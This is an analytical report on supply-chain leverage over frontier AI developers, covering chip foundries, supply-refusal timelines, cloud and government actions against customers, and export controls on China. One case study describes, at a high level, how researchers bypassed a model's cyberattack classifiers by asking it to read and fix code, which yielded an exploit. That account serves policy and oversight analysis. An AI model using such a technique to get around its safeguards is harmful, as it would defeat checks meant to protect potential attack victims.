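Intel and Samsung have caught up with TSMC in bringing 2-nanometre chips to market. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights expected TSMC's first in the third quarter. The products were Intel's Panther Lake processor for PCs and Samsung's Exynos 2600 for phones, so both companies were manufacturing their own designs, which is an easier test than making AI chips for another company.

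Samsung has so far won little of that business. Its share of the foundry market fell from 9% in early 2025 to 6% in the third quarter of 2026, even though TSMC could not meet demand for advanced chips. Counterpoint Research considers Samsung's yield, the proportion of chips on each wafer that work, the key to winning advanced orders. A low yield is especially costly for AI chips because they are large, so a single defect can ruin more of the wafer.

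A few customers have committed to Intel or Samsung anyway. Microsoft said in February 2024 that it would have one of its chips made on Intel's 18A process. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to a $16.5 billion contract, running to 2033, for Samsung to make Tesla's AI6 chip in Taylor, Texas. Tesla mainly develops chips for cars and robots, but Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, so the contract could eventually give a frontier developer an alternative to TSMC. Musk also said in November 2025 that Tesla would probably have to build its own very large chip factory.

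Japan is trying to create a new chip manufacturer, Rapidus, with government money. Rapidus made working 2-nanometre transistors on a prototype line in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. It would then have to show it can produce large chips reliably and in quantity, which Samsung has found difficult despite decades of experience.

TSMC took more than four years to get its first Arizona factory from announcement, in May 2020, to high-volume production, in late 2024, using a process it had already developed in Taiwan. A newcomer would also have to develop the process. TSMC's position at the leading edge therefore looks secure for several years, although a developer that needs only some of its chips from elsewhere could find a partial substitute sooner.

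All of these plans still depend on ASML, because Intel, Samsung and Rapidus all use its EUV machines. The plans would do more to change which government can intervene. Samsung has a factory in Texas, and Intel and TSMC have factories in Arizona, including Intel's most advanced one. If more AI chips were made in these factories, the United States could order a halt to their production without asking Taiwan.

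### Why a refusal by a chip supplier acts slowly

If Nvidia or TSMC refused to supply a developer, the developer's installed chips would keep running, and the loss of new chips would take time to have an effect. According to Epoch AI, TSMC finishes the processor wafer about 10 weeks before the complete chip ships, and packaging starts about 8 weeks before shipping. Installing the chips in a data centre then takes weeks or months. If installation takes three to six months, a halt at TSMC would begin to slow the growth of a developer's compute only after five to eight months. In that time, the developer could complete several training runs of several weeks each.

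Inventories add to the delay. In January 2026, Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at production cost, including $8.8 billion each of finished and partly finished products. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 chips at the end of 2025, which it probably intended for China. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so this stock alone equalled 40% of the compute OpenAI was using.

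Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If every chip designer had then stopped supplying chips for OpenAI's use, and no more had arrived, OpenAI would have lost further growth but kept all 1.74 million. Epoch AI calculates that with one million, a developer could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. The refusal would not have taken any model offline, and it probably would not have interrupted any training run.

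The loss would have been large over the following year, though. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its compute also tripled, it would have 5.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the refusal would have left it with a third of that. A refusal one year earlier would have left it with 386,000 at the end of 2025, or 22% of what it actually had.

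These figures assume that deliveries stop immediately. If TSMC had refused instead, chips already in production would have kept arriving for five to eight months. OpenAI added an average of about 113,000 H100-equivalents a month in 2025, so at that pace its compute would have reached 2.3 million to 2.7 million H100-equivalents before it stopped growing.

It might have kept growing even then, because OpenAI could have outbid other cloud customers for existing chips. To prevent this, a chip designer would need contracts that restrict what clouds do with chips they have already bought, and clouds would probably resist such terms. Refusals by chip suppliers are therefore better suited to a long dispute, such as one over whether a developer may build a much larger model next year, than to an emergency.

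ASML's leverage would take even longer to have an effect, because TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has if ASML stopped shipping new ones. The five designers shipped 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Had production stayed at that level through 2026, it would have added 18 million to a world total of about 20 million, nearly doubling the world's AI compute. TSMC could also have given AI a larger share of its leading-edge wafers, as far as packaging and memory allowed. Stopping ASML's deliveries could help hold back growth over several years, but it would do almost nothing about a model that is dangerous today.

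### Whether these suppliers would refuse a customer

In public statements in 2026, these suppliers talked mostly about producing more. Tan told investors in the autumn that Broadcom had secured enough supply to double its AI revenue to about $115 billion in 2027 and double it again in 2028. Demand exceeded even that supply, and he promised to "work to improve supply". Samsung forecast rapid growth in memory sales, and TSMC raised both its capacity targets and its prices.

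These statements show how much money a refusal would put at risk. They do not prove that the companies would supply a developer in all circumstances, because companies are unlikely to set out safety policies on investor calls. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has worked with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on financing for more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion, for Anthropic, closed in June 2026. If Broadcom stopped supplying Anthropic, it would lose a customer and might also undermine the deals that pay for its own chips.

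In-house chips make this problem worse. If one customer does not get a GPU, Nvidia can sell it to another, at least while chips are scarce. Broadcom would have more trouble finding another buyer for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. OpenAI says the chip can run any large language model, but built it around its own models and software, so a new user would have to adapt to it. Broadcom could more easily redirect TPUs from Anthropic to Google, if Google agreed and had room for them.

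TSMC is in a stronger position to refuse a single developer. Its 3-nanometre lines are full, so other customers would probably take the capacity freed by a cancelled Jalapeño order. Refusing Nvidia would be far more costly and would hurt many companies that had done nothing wrong.

In August 2025, Nvidia said publicly that its chips do not have "kill switches" and should not have them. Nvidia can still refuse future sales, but without them it has no quick way, for now, to act against chips it has already sold.

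Since these companies see little of what customers do with their hardware, they are more likely to act on a government's instructions, as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML have done by withholding products from Chinese customers. An order would also give them some protection against breach-of-contract claims. For the two largest memory makers, the order would probably have to come from South Korea, or at least have its support.

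## Case reports: clouds and governments acting against a customer

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. A day earlier, the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's main cloud providers, had told officials about a flaw in one of them. This is the clearest case so far of a cloud company helping to correct a frontier developer. Amazon passed on information but did not cut off any compute, and the government gave its order to Anthropic.

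Nobody has publicly reported a cloud provider cutting off a frontier developer on safety grounds. The closest cases are two in which the government acted against Anthropic and three in which a cloud provider dropped a customer that was not an AI developer.

| Case | Who noticed | Who decided | Lever | Speed | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Amazon's researchers | Commerce Department | Export control order to Anthropic | Under five hours from the written order | Yes, until the government lifted it after 18 days |
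| Supply-chain-risk designation, February 2026 | The Pentagon, in a contract dispute | Defense Secretary Hegseth | Ban on military contractors' business with Anthropic | "Effective immediately" | Only for military work |
| Parler, January 2021 | Amazon | Amazon | End of hosting | About a day after notice | For five weeks |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Journalists | Microsoft | End of some storage and AI services | Seven weeks after the news report | Partly, since the unit had reportedly moved its data |
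| Railway, May 2026 | Nobody, as it was a mistake | An automated Google process | Account suspension | At once | No, Google reversed it within 20 minutes |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ mainly in their safeguards. Mythos 5 is extremely good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to ask for help with a cyberattack.

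Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon told Anthropic first. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models were a concern. At least five other worried companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

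On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* puts the 90-minute deadline after the written order. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

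American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered many users in the country and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. With good enough identity checks, it could have kept serving Americans.

Talks had reached an impasse by June 16. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day, and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's soon after. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the episode as the first time a government had caused the suspension of general access to a model.

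### Whether the flaw justified the order

Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow. By its account, the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws in it. Fable found a small number of vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

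Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model, because none knows how to prevent every jailbreak. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do it through a transparent process set out in law.

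Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and also thought the response was out of proportion. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending computer systems need to ask. But one official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

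Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome of its own tests, but it named the models and described what they could do. The government has not published a comparable technical case. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

The technique may not have been the government's main concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had told officials that it was adding about 50 organisations to a list of 111 approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Amazon's warning may therefore have set off a decision that part of the government already wanted.

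In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The episode was a correction in the sense that Anthropic withdrew and changed a model because others judged it dangerous, whether or not they were right.

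The order's legal basis is also uncertain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export control powers of this kind. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because the powers were not designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. Anthropic obeyed the order anyway and negotiated.

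### What Amazon contributed

Amazon found the jailbreak by testing the model, not by monitoring its data centres. A skilled researcher at any company with access to Fable could have done the same. The case is therefore not evidence that cloud providers can detect a dangerous model from how a customer uses compute.

Amazon's advantage was its access to people in power and, probably, its credibility. Jassy was already on the phone with the White House. Officials could not easily dismiss the warning as an attack by a competitor because Amazon, though it develops its own models, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon gave the warning even though a supplier with such a large stake might be expected to keep quiet about a developer's problems. But Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected the warning to lead to export controls, so the call is weak evidence that Amazon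 would knowingly put its investment at risk.

Talking to the government carried much less risk than Amazon's stronger options. Amazon sells Claude through its own cloud platform and could have stopped offering Fable there, but no published account describes it doing so before the order. It could also have suspended Anthropic's compute, but that would have disrupted Anthropic's other models and research and might have breached Amazon's contract.

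The government also got a more precise correction by going to the developer. Anthropic could switch off two models and leave Opus 4.8 running, which a cloud provider renting out chips generally could not have done.

One department made the decision and one company, Anthropic, obeyed it, so no supplier had to refuse anything. If Anthropic had defied the order, the government could have turned to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and their response would have tested whether suppliers can serve as a second way to stop a developer.

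### The Pentagon's ban on business with Anthropic

Four months earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a measure that would have worked through suppliers. The Pentagon was trying to get Anthropic to remove restrictions that the company considered necessary for safety, not to correct a dangerous model.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These restrictions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model.

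On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to give in. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk, which lets the military exclude a supplier on security grounds, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth posted on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* notes that the government usually reserves such penalties for companies from adversarial countries, such as Huawei.

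Taken literally, Hegseth's statement would have cut Anthropic off from its cloud providers. Amazon and Google supplied nearly all of its compute at the end of 2025, and both sell cloud services to the military, as does Microsoft. If renting chips to Anthropic counted as commercial activity, each provider would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology*, called it "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude". One official could have cut off nearly all of Anthropic's compute, which would otherwise have required Amazon and Google to agree.

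But the cloud providers kept Anthropic as a customer. Claude stayed online, and by Anthropic's count more than a million people signed up for it each day in the following week. When the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the notice as covering only customers who used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar view. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes the company as concluding that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

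Amazon and Google evidently read the rule narrowly too. Anthropic made its current minimum commitments to Google in April 2026 and to Amazon in May, both after the designation. SpaceX, another large military contractor, also began renting compute to Anthropic in May. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, promised to follow the government's direction and look for other AI models. It bought Claude and expected little disruption from replacing it, while the clouds stood to lose a huge customer.

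The clouds had good legal grounds for staying with Anthropic. Anthony Kuhn, a lawyer, told Defense One that the statute did not let Hegseth bar private companies from working with one another. Anthropic might also have sued contractors that cut ties to please the Pentagon. The broad ban in February was a social media post aimed at companies that had strong reasons to look for a narrower interpretation. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department sent its order directly to Anthropic in writing and threatened penalties. Anthropic obeyed the same evening, even though lawyers doubted that order's legality too.

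### How the courts have ruled

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) separates them this way:

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: judge blocks the designation for now | April 8: judges refuse to pause the designation |
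| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on the measure that threatened the clouds, a ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. She called it a "secondary boycott" and found that Hegseth had no statutory authority for it. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. A few days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, but she did not accept that it could punish a critic this broadly.

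The Washington court considered a narrower question about military purchasing. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the statute covers efforts to sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system so as to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that this required hostile intent. The majority disagreed, holding that what matters under the law is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive and deliberately subversive acts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the ruling leaves in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

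Neither ruling requires a cloud provider to stop serving Anthropic's other customers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

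If the Washington ruling stands, it could discourage suppliers from acting as correction points. Henderson warned that a contractor would count as a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares this concern. A cloud provider that reserved the right to suspend a developer's model might lose its own military contracts if it considered the model dangerous but the Pentagon depended on it.

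The courts could have done little to help Anthropic if the clouds had obeyed Hegseth at once. Anthropic won its first court order on March 26, 27 days after the announcement, and would have spent those weeks without most of its compute. That delay would help a government trying to stop a dangerous project, but it would be disastrous for a developer that had done nothing wrong.

### Customers that clouds have dropped

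Cloud providers have acted on their own against customers outside the AI industry. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would stop hosting it the following night. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence over the previous weeks and did not believe Parler could moderate such posts adequately. Apple and Google also removed Parler's app from their stores.

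Parler sued, arguing that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice. On January 21 a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, partly because Parler had not denied breaking its agreement. The suspension clauses in a standard contract took effect quickly and survived an early legal challenge. Parler returned on February 15 with a smaller hosting company. It was offline for five weeks, a long time for a social network, even though it needed only ordinary servers, which are much easier to replace than a large cluster of AI chips.

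Amazon could see Parler's offending posts because many of them were public. Microsoft had a harder problem in August 2025, when the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. An earlier review for Microsoft had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company ordered a new review, and on September 25 it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

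Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's content. The records supported parts of the story, but Microsoft searched for the relevant ones only after journalists had told it what to look for. The unit reportedly moved its data within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's refusal came too late to stop the activity, but it showed that a large cloud company would restrict a government customer over how it used the service.

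Google suspended Railway, a company that runs other companies' software in the cloud, by mistake. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's account. On May 19, 2026, an automated process at Google suspended many accounts, including Railway's, without warning. Railway contacted Google, which restored access to the account at 22:29 UTC, less than 20 minutes after Railway's monitoring first detected trouble. The outage still lasted about eight hours because Railway's disks, computers and network connections had to recover separately.

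The failure also spread to parts of Railway that did not run on Google's cloud. Railway had its own hardware and also rented from Amazon, but its system for directing traffic depended on a service hosted by Google. When stored copies of the routes expired, customers could no longer reach machines that were still running. A supplier can therefore have more power over a customer than its share of the customer's compute suggests. If a developer's software for assigning work to several clouds ran on only one of them, that cloud's provider might be able to disrupt the developer's work on all of them.

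The case is also a warning about using temporary suspensions against a suspected danger. Railway got its disks back with its data in under two hours, so the suspension was reversible, but ending it did not immediately end the harm. A single interruption, even an accidental one, can also persuade a customer to make sure that no supplier can cause another. Railway responded by planning to keep Google only as a backup for the most critical parts of its system. One of its customers had already made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud, according to InfoQ (2026).

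### The largest customers

None of these three customers was nearly as valuable to a cloud provider as a frontier developer is. *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (Sharwood, 2026) puts Railway's spending at over $10 million. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is thousands of times as large, so Google would have a much stronger reason to call Anthropic before suspending any of its services.

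The cases are also a biased sample, because a dispute usually becomes public only when it goes badly. If a cloud provider privately told a developer to fix a model or lose capacity, and the developer fixed it, both companies would have reasons to keep quiet. If a provider noticed a danger and chose not to act, outsiders would be even less likely to hear of it. The public cases are therefore evidence of what suppliers and governments can do, but not of how often suppliers act when they should.

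Nor does the absence of a known refusal prove that clouds would never refuse. SpaceX has not reclaimed its compute from Anthropic as Musk said it could, for example, but it may not have had a safety reason to. Suppose that clouds had faced five situations in which they should have cut off a frontier developer, and had the same chance *p* of doing so each time. The probability of seeing no refusals would be:

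(1 − *p*)⁵

This probability stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 45%, so five failures to act would be compatible with clouds that act almost half the time. After twenty failures, the upper limit on *p* would fall to about 14%. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such situations have occurred, or whether any have. A regulator could start to find out by requiring clouds to report confidentially each time they suspend a frontier developer, threaten to, or decide not to after a safety warning.

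## Export controls: what happened when chips and chipmaking machines were withheld

The United States and its allies have kept the most advanced chipmaking machines from China since 2019 and the most advanced AI chips since 2022. This is the longest real test of leverage high in the supply chain, because governments have directed ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers to refuse many of the same customers for years. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, but its developers have kept training new models, apparently in part on chips they cannot legally import.

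### How the controls grew

The first important refusal came in 2019, when the Dutch government, after American lobbying, did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. ASML has never delivered one to China. The United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist the same year, and in 2020 it began to require a licence for chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

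In October 2022 the US Commerce Department extended the controls to the whole of China, covering AI chips above certain performance limits and the machines for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay within the limits, and what it could sell then changed repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits |
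| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts purchases |
| January 2026 | It starts to consider licences for the much faster H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader rule that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026.

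The H200 was the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China, as McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls. Washington cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*), but in July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

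By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That estimate comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended on October 25. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for about $4,000, far below the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sales or the estimate is too high.

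### The governments that had to agree

When states direct the suppliers, the number of governments matters more than the number of companies. Five governments have authority over the main suppliers:

| Government | Suppliers | When controls reached them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, AMD, Lam Research, Applied Materials | October 2022 for most advanced chips and machines |
| Netherlands | ASML | 2019 for EUV, September 2023 for its more advanced older machines |
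| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon | July 2023 |
| Taiwan | TSMC | 2020 through an American rule; Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC, China's leading foundry, in June 2025 |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix | December 2024, through an American rule on memory |

The United States can restrict some foreign suppliers directly because its export rules also cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. TSMC therefore stopped supplying Huawei nearly five years before Taiwan's government put Huawei on its own control list. Washington still wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own rules for chipmaking machines, even though American rules can in principle apply to much of the chip supply chain. The Dutch and Japanese rules came nine to eleven months after the American rules of October 2022.

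The Netherlands and Japan still only partly match American controls. According to Epoch AI's study of whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia, American controls cover Lam Research's machines for etching the connections between vertically stacked chips, but Tokyo Electron can still sell its own to China. Most of the machines that bond the layers together are also uncontrolled. At Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. As of November 2026, American senators were still proposing laws to make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

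The delay before the American memory rule took effect gave Chinese companies time to buy about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for 1 to 2 million Huawei chips and would run out during 2026, so the ban on new sales took more than a year to have its full effect. Huawei also obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying it. Foundries now have to presume that an advanced chip from a designer without approval is a restricted AI chip, and the November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

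Even within one government, several people may have to agree to restrict sales. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have delayed to protect relations with Beijing. The two departments' quarrel also shows in the announcement of a new rule that month. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued it, is part of Commerce.

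The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for records until months later, in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. A chip designer can evidently cut off one customer quickly once a government asks questions.

China also has leverage. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Beijing responded to American pressure by cutting off rare earth minerals and magnets. Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to restart those shipments.

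### China's share of AI compute

Epoch AI has estimated China's share of AI compute in two ways. The first uses customs records and estimates of Chinese production to work out where chips ended up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses this method to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The second method adds up the compute that companies own, and it put China's share at about 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises that share to a little over 8%, fairly close to the first estimate.

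Individual sites show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images of cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% as many as SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The Huawei site's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, so it provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with roughly 890 for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. China can make up for weaker chips with more electricity, but only if it has enough chips.

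It does not yet. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are also much faster, so the totals are 880,000 and 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most about 6% within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty. The Huawei figure comes from adding up the memory available to it, since memory limits how many chips it can finish:

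| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The exact mix of chips is uncertain, but the total matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. About a third still depend on foreign memory, and half use memory too slow for some AI work.

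Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The gap between the two companies is then the ratio of their usable memory multiplied by the ratio of computing power per gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's memory production grows quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, which offsets much of the gain. By 2028 Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei got ten times as much memory from smuggling as from domestic suppliers, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

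### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after the controls tightened in October 2023. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress found no public evidence of it before then, but industry sources described large operations by early 2024. Journalists later interviewed participants in eight networks that had each completed deals worth more than $100 million.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes the most detailed estimate of the number of chips diverted to China. It starts from indictments and news investigations, which describe about 280,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025. If these cases were a quarter of the total, the total would be about 1.1 million. After allowing for uncertainty about the detection rate, and for the possibility that some allegations are false or some chips never reached China, Epoch AI gets a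 median of 530,000. A separate estimate, based on the number of Chinese sellers and how much each sells, gives 700,000. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates are similar. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an equally wide range. The Center for a New American Security estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. It also found listings on Chinese online marketplaces that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but considered them unreliable (CNAS, 2025). These estimates share some evidence, so they support each other less than independent estimates would.

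Smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute but a third of China's. By the median estimate, they provided about as much compute as xAI had at the end of 2025. Smuggling that hardly changes the balance between two countries could therefore equip one frontier developer, if it could gather all the chips.

Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries instead of importing them. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026. Nobody has published a good measure of how much they rent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot sell in China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, says the training may have happened in data centres abroad.

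The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, which gives a rough idea of how much compute Chinese users would have rented abroad without it. At about $40,000 for a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100, that money would buy 2.8 million to 3.9 million H100-equivalents. Some of the lost sales would have served other customers, and some of the money would have gone on networking. But if even a third of that compute was for Chinese users, they were set to rent more new compute abroad in a year than Huawei makes.

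Under the new rule, which took effect on November 19, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. American regulators score a chip by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million is low, equal to about 760 H100s, or less than 1% of Huawei's Horinger site.

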